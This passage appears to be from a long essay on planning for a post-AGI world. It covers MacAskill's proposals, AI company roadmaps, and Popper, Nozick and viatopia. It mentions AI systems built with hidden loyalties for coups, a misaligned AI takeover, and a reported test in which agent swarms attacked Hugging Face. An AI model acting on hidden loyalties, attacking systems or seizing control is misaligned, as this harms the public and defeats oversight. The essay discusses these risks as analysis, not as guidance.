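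Little in politics has lasted, which seems to be evidence against any future political arrangement lasting. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but it doesn't show that politics is about to settle. He estimates that the variance in the future's possible value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

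### Proposals for space, digital minds, coups and AI character

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, turns these arguments into a long list of proposals, many of which he expects to prove misguided or even harmful. He suggests banning large claims on resources in space or requiring international approval for them. Such rules might take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He also thinks negotiators could add a short clause on travel beyond the Solar System to a new treaty with little resistance, because hardly anyone cares about the issue yet.

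The immediate danger in space may be smaller than that essay implies. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse estimate a chance of about 5 per cent that growth in space would give the first mover a decisive advantage, and about 85 per cent that it would give a large lead from which others could still recover.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not know which digital minds, if any, will be conscious, and they mainly want research. They suggest considering whether digital minds should be able to own property, make contracts and refuse some tasks. They also raise a possible right to leave certain conditions permanently, because someone could restore a saved copy of a digital person who had chosen to stop. If MacAskill is right that nearly all future beings will be digital, mistakes about how to treat them would affect almost everyone. He doubts the AIs will be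 able to argue their own case, since companies that profit from owning them have a reason to train them not to.

The work on coups is more concrete. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in another paper on Forethought's list, start from the fact that coups have always needed many people's cooperation. AI could remove that need in three ways. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to him. An AI company's leaders might build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders might keep the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves. The remedies include rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the threat convincing but notes that there has been little empirical study of it, so nobody yet knows how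 well an audit would catch a carefully hidden loyalty.

These worries all bear on what character an AI should have. Developers write documents called model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave. Suppose a specification tells an AI to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Somebody has to decide in advance how sure the AI must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If it never refuses, it is an ideal tool for a coup, but if it refuses too readily, officials will have handed part of the government to a machine. James Tillman, also on Forethought's list, warns that today's answers may carry over by default to much more capable models, because training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations are all hard to change.

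Slowing the explosion would make all these problems easier. MacAskill suggests that a country with a secure lead could go slower, or that rivals could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest an earlier start in exchange for a slower explosion, which would mean going faster now.

### If alignment fails

The most obvious objection to all this preparation is that it assumes humans will still be in charge. If a misaligned AI takes over, the treaty on asteroids will not matter.

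That makes the work less valuable, but not worthless. Someone who thinks alignment has a 40 per cent chance of success should discount work that is useful only if alignment succeeds by 60 per cent. Some of the work might also help if alignment fails. MacAskill imagines an AI that has taken over but cares a little about people, so it leaves them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it controls the resources outside the Solar System. Trying to give AIs decent values as well as obedience makes this outcome somewhat more likely, though it could also make them less willing to accept correction.

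Success at alignment would make the danger of a coup worse, because Davidson's plotters need machines that reliably do what they are told. Who gives the orders matters more as developers get better at producing such machines, so advisers should think about coups before alignment is solved. The objection that alignment should come first is much stronger against work on how to divide the galaxies, which presumably matters only if people survive with their power intact.

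### Washing out and backfiring

Another objection is that present efforts will make no predictable difference in the long run. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* grants that events this century may have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether they will make the future better. If a decision eliminates half of the possible futures, good and bad alike, uncertainty falls but the expected value stays the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also doubts that the effects would last. He thinks one power could impose its values everywhere only after a very sudden takeoff, which he considers unlikely, and that even this power would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

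A billion years is long enough for most purposes. But Hanson's doubt about takeoff is serious, because many competing powers would keep disrupting one another's plans. MacAskill replies that strong defences could preserve a division of territory without a single ruler, and that feedback loops in AI research could turn even a small lead into dominance.

He also argues that people who work only on preventing extinction face the same difficulty. If humans died out, he puts the chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation at more than half, and the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about half. If we take both as exactly half and as independent, the chance that nobody would is

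0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Anyone who refuses to judge which civilisation would be better should value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than they otherwise would, and would have no long-term reason to prefer humans to an AI that took over. Most people do make such judgements, and MacAskill sees no principle that allows judgements about aliens and machines but forbids them about different human governments.

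This shows that his critics are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgements are accurate. Some proposals need very little foresight, since people can be fairly confident that the world would be worse if one man commanded every soldier. The critics have a good case for research before action when it is unclear whether a proposal would do more good than harm. Putting all AI development into a single project might stop companies from cutting corners on safety, but it would also create the concentration of power that the coup researchers fear. Granting AIs rights might prevent great cruelty and make them less inclined to rebel, or it might help them displace people peacefully.

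### Rules written in ignorance

Acting early is also risky, because people who know little about digital minds might write rules that last for centuries. MacAskill shares this worry and proposes laws that expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. After five years they opened talks on permanent ones, which took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

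If technology moves ten times as fast, a law that lasts 20 years would span two centuries of ordinary progress, so calendar years may be the wrong unit for setting when laws expire. MacAskill suggests letting a law expire after a certain amount of computation instead. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of computation at the present rate would last less than four years.

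Expiry dates free people from rules they come to regret, but they also cut short the protection that good rules provide. A ban on seizing asteroids would do little good if it lapsed just after one country had become strong enough to seize them all. Whoever holds power when a rule expires will also decide whether to renew it, which brings back the problem that the veil of ignorance was supposed to solve. Temporary rules are therefore better suited to questions people expect to learn more about, such as what digital minds need, than to limiting the powerful.

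Having no rule is rarely neutral either. MacAskill thinks that without an agreement on space, the first country or company to grab its resources will probably keep them. That would settle who owns them for a long time without anyone having considered the question.

### Reasons and occasions

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave several reasons for turning to this subject. AI had progressed astonishingly fast, and he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating because he thought such speculation would have little effect, but he had since seen early work on alignment become influential. He also said his background in philosophy suited him to large, messy questions.

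Only some of these reasons count in favour of planning. His training explains why he took up the work but gives nobody else a reason to. The influence of the alignment pioneers shows that early writing can change what people discuss, though not that it will change events for the better. Shorter timelines make the work urgent but do not make the future easier to foresee. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, diplomats can wait if superintelligence is forty years away but are already late if it is eight years away. In both cases, the treaty is worth negotiating only if it would still matter after superintelligence arrives and they have some idea of what it should say.

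MacAskill had earlier argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence for people alive today to live at the most important moment in history, and that technological progress had been steady for a century. He gave up these views on timing partly because, by his informal count, people who reasoned from underlying mechanisms had predicted Covid, solar power and AI better than those who extended broad trends. He regretted not keeping a formal score, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

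MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion this century is more likely than not, but they do not ask readers to be sure of it. They compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison holds for inexpensive measures, such as training officials to use AI or studying what digital minds might need. Slowing AI development or sharing control of it with a rival would require far greater sacrifices, and governments would want to be much surer that an explosion was coming before agreeing to either.

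## What AI companies' roadmaps say about the world after AGI

The companies that might start an intelligence explosion have published accounts of where it would lead. The fullest come from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. To plan with these accounts, readers need to know how far past AGI they reach, how specific they are, and who is supposed to make the decisions.

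### OpenAI's principles and dates

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Despite the title, most of it concerns the period before AGI. OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems in steps, so that people had time to adapt, and to improve its alignment methods along the way.

The part on the long term takes up only a few paragraphs. OpenAI described the first AGI as one point on a continuum of intelligence and thought progress would probably continue from there. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and so could a dictatorship with a decisive lead. If things went well, it said, people would flourish to a degree "probably impossible for any of us to fully visualize yet", which is a milder version of Vinge's claim that we can't predict what comes after the singularity.

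OpenAI was more specific about institutions, but the ones it described were for governing AI companies. It wanted independent audits and government knowledge of the largest training runs. It had capped its investors' returns, and its nonprofit parent could cancel OpenAI's obligations to them if safety required it.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret drilling or plan to stop, but promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some unspecified time. He worried that such a company would keep waiting for conclusive proof of a crisis that never came. OpenAI had said it would change course if the dangers of releasing its systems began to outweigh the benefits, but it gave no test for when that had happened.

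In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman went further. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and then described what he expected beyond it. He seems to have meant a point of no return, whereas Vinge's horizon was a limit to understanding. Fortune (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but he called the present feedback loop, in which people use AI tools to build better AI, only a "larval version" of self-improvement.

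He also gave a reason for expecting no wall. Exponential progress, he wrote, always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but it is one smooth curve. If capability doubles every T years, then over any period of h years it grows by a factor of

f(t + h) / f(t) = 2^(h/T)

which does not depend on the date t. With a doubling every year, the next decade always promises a thousandfold increase, and the last one always looks like a slow climb from almost nothing. No date on such a curve is special, so the curve has no event horizon in either sense. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects prediction to fail at one particular moment. But it is about how change feels to people living through it, and it would not have told a reader in 2025 what 2035 would be like.

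Altman's near-term forecasts were specific enough to check. He expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. The first forecast has held up well. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, cites this as a sign of how far the two leading American companies have pulled ahead.

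Altman was much vaguer about the 2030s. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant, and people to still love their families and swim in lakes. By 2035, they might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next, though he found it hard to imagine what they would have discovered by then. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that people could consider policies they never could before, though he did not name any. *Thanks For the Memos* thanks him for sharing his thoughts but objects that he was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

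### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei went into far more detail in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that shares its title with the critical account of Kurzweil. He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which is a higher bar. He defines it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He leaves aside when it will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards if everything went right.

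Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and he thinks they should ask the same about extra intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Similarly, a very clever AI would have to wait for cells to grow, for data from instruments nobody has built yet, and for people to change their habits or laws. It also couldn't overcome physical limits or predict chaotic systems far ahead, however intelligent it was.

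His forecast for biology follows from this. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that with a much larger number of brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress into five to ten years.

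Amodei doubts that research could go a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to follow others. If a fraction w of the time a project takes is waiting that nobody can shorten, then however fast the thinking becomes, the project cannot speed up by more than

1 / w

Progress can speed up tenfold only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most a tenth of the time it now takes, and a hundredfold only if waiting makes up at most a hundredth. Clinical trials seem to be an obstacle even to a tenfold speedup. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

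He predicts that within this period medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. A century at that rate would reduce them by

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

and a reduction of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. So the trend supports his general picture but not quite his figure. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years, as life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century, though he grants that the earlier gain came mostly from saving children. Even if it happened, he adds, nobody could be sure of it within ten years.

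These forecasts are reasoned, and biologists can dispute each step of the reasoning. Forecasts of this kind should also be the most likely to remain accurate after superintelligence arrives, because they depend on facts about cells and on people still wanting to be healthy.

### Where the detail runs out

Amodei is less confident about poverty. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, ignoring population growth, the region's income per person would rise from the $2,000 he gives to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years.

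Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, so he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the lead in powerful AI, denies its adversaries chips and offers to share the benefits with any country that supports it. He hopes this advantage might last and produce an "eternal 1991". That would be a lock-in of the sort MacAskill studies, though Amodei would welcome it. He also suggests that AI could help courts judge more evenly and citizens claim what the state owes them, but admits that these ideas are vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian.

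Amodei finds the economy the hardest subject. For a while people would still have work, doing the parts of each job that machines could not. In the long run AI would become so cheap and capable that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income, which he thinks could be only a small part of the answer, and an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He suspects that people will need something stranger that nobody has yet described well.

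Amodei's confidence falls as he moves from biology to institutions, as Nielsen's did in 1998 when he moved from physics to society. Amodei's theory explains why, since it holds that extra intelligence helps most where nature is the main obstacle and less where people have to agree. But a government preparing for AGI mostly needs advice about problems that require people to agree.

### Back to the threshold

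The companies' documents from 2026 are mostly about getting to powerful AI safely. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027, and to think like another state's national security adviser. The adviser would want to know whether the newcomers were hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use them, and how they would affect everyone else's jobs.

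He predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and repeated that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Even growth of 20 per cent would only just produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, and is far slower than the growth in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

Some of the rules Amodei proposed in January would also matter after AGI. He wanted stronger law against mass surveillance by AI, perhaps even an amendment to the American constitution, and an international taboo on using AI to impose totalitarian rule. He shared Davidson's worry about coups carried out using AI, and suggested that branches of government other than the executive help oversee autonomous weapons. These rules set specific limits on what rulers may do, but they don't address how people will earn a living.

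The companies' most precise dates are for automating their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It added that if the trend held, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

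By September this progress had alarmed Amodei, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for companies to slow down, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He asked for outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, admitted that the crisis had come, which Alexander's oil firm never does, and Altman agreed with him.

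Amodei thought a slower pace of AI development might gain a year or two. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would use the time to improve their operations, work on alignment, study the insides of their models and do more testing. Amodei added that society would also have longer to deliberate, but he did not include designing post-AGI institutions among the companies' tasks.

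In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of progress at the frontier. He still thought a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable.

| Document | Reach | What it describes past AGI | Stated uncertainty |
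|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | Superintelligence, without dates | Flourishing and grave risks, in outline | Most expert predictions have been wrong so far |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Cures, growth, a lead for democracies | Most details may be wrong; least sure about the economy |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | To 2035 | Abundance, robots, rapid discovery | Hard to imagine the discoveries of 2035 |
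| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | The arrival of powerful AI and the years just after | Five kinds of risk, with defences | Some or all of the risks may never appear |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* and its sequel (2026) | Mainly the next year or two | Benefits, briefly | Some steps may be much harder than others |

These roadmaps therefore mostly describe the path to AGI and list benefits beyond it. The main exception is Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he argues for the benefits field by field and states how confident he is in each. The complaint about missing institutions is fair for Altman but needs qualifying for Amodei, who has proposed an alliance and several legal limits. Neither describes how people would own things, earn money or hold power once machines did most of the work.

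### Who would decide

Altman's plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". OpenAI had said much the same in 2023, when it hoped the world's institutions would agree on the bounds. But Altman does not say which institutions these are, or what happens if they disagree. Few people would object to OpenAI's 2023 statement that humanity should determine its own future, but it does not settle either question.

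Amodei wants people to keep making the main decisions. He does not think governments should hand economic policy to an AI or replace judges with one. He would leave less to machines than Bostrom or Plan A would. But he expects politics to be slow. In another essay, he compares the meeting of AI and political institutions to the hobbits' attempt to hurry Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

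The governments he appealed to in September were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If governments decline to act, companies keep deciding by default, even if they recommend that society decide.

Meanwhile, embedded evaluators are meant to keep a check on the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that this will work without the force of law. Bank supervisors can work among a bank's staff because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator working at Anthropic for a fifth of what the staff there earn would eventually apply for a job at the company. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi found that companies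 were giving them less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That accusation is hard to defend after Amodei's November essay. In it, as thezvi quotes him, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also wanted American states to stay free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm.

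### What the companies stand to gain

A company that sells AI has an interest in describing a future that customers and investors can picture and would like to live in. Amodei raised this problem himself in 2024, explaining that he had said little about the benefits of AI because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and because too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. He wrote about them anyway because he thought people also need something to hope for.

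Amodei's defenders point to his record. *Dario Amodei's Vision* describes him, in contrast to Altman, as an experienced scientist who is known for stressing risks and is not a salesman. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Even Karpf believes the concern is genuine, though he thinks it comes second to commercial ambition and notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

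Gloomy predictions don't prove that a forecaster is disinterested. A salesman would not normally announce that his product may put half of junior office workers out of a job, but investors can take the same forecast as a sign of how much work the product could do. The uneven detail of the 2024 essay doesn't show whether its forecasts are disinterested either. A company with something to sell would be specific about cures and vague about who will own the machines, but so would an honest forecaster who found medicine easier to predict than politics.

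The better test is whether outsiders can check the reasoning. They can check Amodei's claims about biology, but they have less to work with on safety, where thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful companies can make the risks very small.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft documents for a public sale of shares, and Karpf writes that the company puts its potential market at $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's current annual output. Investors have to forecast whether customers, profits and property rights will survive long enough for the company to collect the money, because the shares are worth buying only if they do. Amodei's 2024 essay suggests that they might for a time, but that the economic system they depend on will eventually stop making sense.

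## Planning without knowing the destination

Amodei expects the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, but he cannot say what should replace it. A government in the same position could still decide who will choose the replacement, by what rules, and how people could undo a bad choice.

A blueprint plan specifies the society to be reached, while a process plan specifies how people will make later choices and leaves the destination open. Suppose two governments are preparing for a time when machines do most of the work. One decides that every adult will receive an equal income from a state fund, which is a blueprint plan. The other adopts a process plan by arranging a public vote every five years on how to share out what the machines produce.

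*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the same distinction between "destination" and "generator" visions, based on what would count as success. The first government succeeds only if incomes end up equal, while the second succeeds as long as people can still vote and their votes still matter, even if they choose an economy nobody had imagined.

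### Popper's two engineers

In *Ideal and reality in society*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1940) compared two kinds of politician. The utopian engineer reasons that every rational action needs an aim, so politicians must draw up a plan of the ideal state before they act. The piecemeal engineer looks for and fights the worst evils in society, using blueprints for single institutions such as health insurance or arbitration courts. He may hope for an ideal society, but his work doesn't depend on knowing what it looks like.

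Popper objected to the utopian engineer on several grounds. Rebuilding a whole society upsets many people for many years, so the rulers have to ignore complaints, including justified ones. The work also outlasts its planners, and if their successors want a different society, the steps already taken may lead away from it. No one knows enough to draw up the plan either, because people learn how institutions work by making small mistakes and correcting them. An engineer can design an entire factory only because earlier engineers built and adjusted many machines.

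Popper also described a limit to prediction long before Vinge did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that knowledge affects events and that nobody can know today what people will discover later, so nobody can predict the course of history. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, and the limit applies at every date. It rules out a complete forecast, but still allows forecasts that new discoveries are unlikely to overturn.

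His advice is harder to follow once machines become very powerful. Piecemeal reform works when mistakes are small and people have time to correct them. A city can change a bad bus timetable the next year, but a government that lets one man command an army of loyal machines may be unable to reverse that decision.

In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) thinks Popper offered a false choice. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse, and reformers can work on them together without rebuilding society. He pictures possible policies as a landscape in which height represents how well a society does. Someone who only walks uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, even if a mountain stands across the valley. His examples of crossing the valley are Roosevelt's New Deal and the British government's reforms after 1945, both of which aimed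 at a kind of society without planning every detail.

Popper had trouble applying his own distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he initially classified the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning, although Soviet central planning later became a standard example of the utopian kind.

### Nozick's framework for many utopias

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers another way to avoid choosing one society. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that Nozick starts from the premise that no two people would choose exactly the same world to live in. His utopia is therefore a framework within which people may found communities of any kind, try to persuade others to join, and leave the ones they dislike, but may not impose a community on anyone else.

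Nozick added an argument that works even if one kind of society is best for everybody. People could look for that society with a design device, which means thinking hard and producing one plan, or with a filter device, which means starting with many candidates and throwing out those that fail. A filter suits people who don't know exactly what they want, because they only need to recognise some of the things they don't want. Nozick asked his readers to imagine cavemen working out the best possible society for all time, and then to consider whether their reasons for smiling at the cavemen also applied to themselves.

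Nozick thought people had to try communities out by living in them, and that computer simulation would not be enough. This works only if there is enough time and a failed community harms nobody outside it. Both conditions seem less likely to hold after AGI, when one community might grow rich or dangerous enough to overwhelm the rest before anyone had learned much from them.

The right to leave also needs an enforcer stronger than any community, and nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. In Nozick's scheme, the enforcer is a minimal state. After AGI, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out, it might have to restrain beings far more capable than people. Someone could also design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go. To protect such minds, the enforcer would have to decide which minds people may create, which is a lot of power for a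 minimal state.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord wanted people to settle the largest questions, but only after long thought. In *The Precipice* (2020) he describes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level, then works out what is worth doing with the future (the "long reflection"), and finally does it. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, in which the reflection might last tens of thousands of years and come before any irreversible decision as large as whether to spread to the stars.

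*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a passage in which MacAskill, who helped to popularise the idea, once imagined perhaps ten billion people debating the meaning of life for 10,000 years. If humanity survives for a billion years, that is 0.001 per cent of its time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he described something closer to Nozick's framework, a "morally exploratory world" in which people choose freely between societies and the best ones win out over time. He now thinks it unwise to insist on a long reflection, since superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years.

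### Drexler's Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, whose AI confinement plan Vinge had criticised in 1993, gave people a selfish reason to cooperate. He named his proposal Paretotopia, after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In it, AI makes the world so rich that everyone can have vastly more of what they want. For most people, making sure this happens at all then matters much more than getting a larger share.

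To see how the argument works, suppose two rivals each have a wealth of 1, and AI could raise their combined wealth to 1,000. An equal split would give each of them 500. One of them considers grabbing 600, at the risk of starting a conflict that leaves both where they began. If the value he puts on wealth grows with its logarithm, the grab makes sense only if the chance p of still reaching abundance satisfies

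p · ln 600 > ln 500

which means p must be above 97 per cent. He shouldn't accept even a 3 per cent risk for the extra 100. But if he values each unit of wealth as much as the last, he could accept a risk of almost 17 per cent. And if he mainly wants to be richer than his rival, abundance doesn't help, because they can't both be ahead.

So the argument depends on what the most powerful people want, and they may not be typical. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* also describes the risk of a "last scramble" for position before any of the abundance arrives.

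### Viatopia

MacAskill proposed a more general goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026). A viatopia is an intermediate stage at which society is on track for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. He contrasts the idea with utopianism and with Popper's piecemeal engineering, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill objects that many huge problems will arrive together, and that the protopian approach of fixing the most urgent one first doesn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

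To work out what a viatopia needs, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society make good decisions about its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

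The exact definition is in a note to the same essay, which also appeared as Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A society is a viatopia if

E[V | society] ≥ 0.5 · V*

where V is the value of the society's whole history, E is the expected value, and V* is the value of a best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

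Let V* be 100. Imagine an argumentative, unsettled society that has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 5. Its expected value is

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56

so it qualifies. Now imagine a rich, peaceful society whose founders have made its values almost impossible to change. It has a 95 per cent chance of staying at 40 and a 5 per cent chance of reaching 100, which gives

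0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 43

and it does not qualify. Most people would probably rather live in the second society. It fails because it is comfortable and stuck, and so will almost certainly miss most of what was possible.

The definition also allows a surprising amount of risk, since the unsettled society qualifies despite a 40 per cent chance of losing nearly everything. For people who don't think value can be measured on a scale, MacAskill offers another version, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The unsettled society would presumably fail this version, because 60 per cent is not a very high probability. It would also fail the original definition if its bad future were worth less than −10. At −50, its expected value would drop to 34.

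### How anyone could estimate the numbers

Nobody can measure these quantities, and the well-informed observer is imaginary. Planners can avoid some of the difficulty by comparing policies instead of grading societies. V* is the same whichever policy a government adopts, so planners don't need to know it to judge which of two policies gives better odds. They need it only to decide whether the society has passed the 50 per cent mark.

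They still have to make value judgements. Someone who thinks that a contented life on Earth is nearly as good as anything could be might score the stuck society's usual future at 90 instead of 40, raising its total to 90.5. The formula helps explain what MacAskill means by "on track", but two honest people could apply it to the same country and get opposite answers.

### Why a process needs less foresight

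A blueprint is a good plan only if it describes a good society that people can reach. A process plan only has to identify conditions that would help in many different futures. MacAskill compares people who plan this way to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep more careers open, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around.

This is the argument about convergent instrumental goals, applied to societies. A machine with an unknown goal will probably want energy, and a society with an unknown goal will probably want knowledge and peace. Neither prediction requires anyone to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, so process plans suit people who believe in a prediction horizon. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that better tools for forecasting, reasoning and negotiating would help under nearly every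 vision it covers. It sorts most of these visions into five overlapping clusters:

| Cluster | Proposal | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Wealth and better bargaining tools make cooperation pay | Nobody gains a decisive lead first |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow their own values and members can leave | Someone can enforce the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures | People put off permanent choices until they know more | Learning more is worth the delay |
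| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited part of the universe in a deal with AIs | The AIs have a reason to keep the deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AIs work out what people would want on reflection | The AIs don't distort those wishes |

Paretotopia belongs to the first cluster, viatopia to the third, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition to the last. Only the cosmic bargain clearly specifies the end state.

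Wealth and technology are useful for any aim, including bad ones, so they would help a dictator as much as a parliament. MacAskill's conditions for steering well are meant to address this problem, but they are much more controversial than his primary goods.

### The values inside a process

Every process favours some values. Nozick admitted that his framework was unacceptable to utopians who want to use force. It is also a poor fit for a religious community that believes anyone who leaves is damned, since the framework treats leaving as a right. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but the design of the debate will reflect someone's opinion about what makes an argument good. In the example of the public vote, the government has to decide whether AIs may vote, and that decision might shape the economy more than anything on the ballot.

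A process also has to be protected from people who would abolish it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that a rule against permanent rules would itself have to be permanent. One solution is to make the framework hard but not impossible to change, like most constitutions, though a rule that is hard enough to change is effectively permanent. The survey still favors liberal pluralism, arguing that if people must lock something in, it should be the framework that leaves the most options open within it.

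Process plans are not neutral, but their mistakes usually seem easier to correct than those of a single blueprint. If everyone follows the same mistaken blueprint, there may be nobody left to learn from, but if a framework lets many communities exist and some go wrong, the others can show people something better.

### What it costs to keep options open

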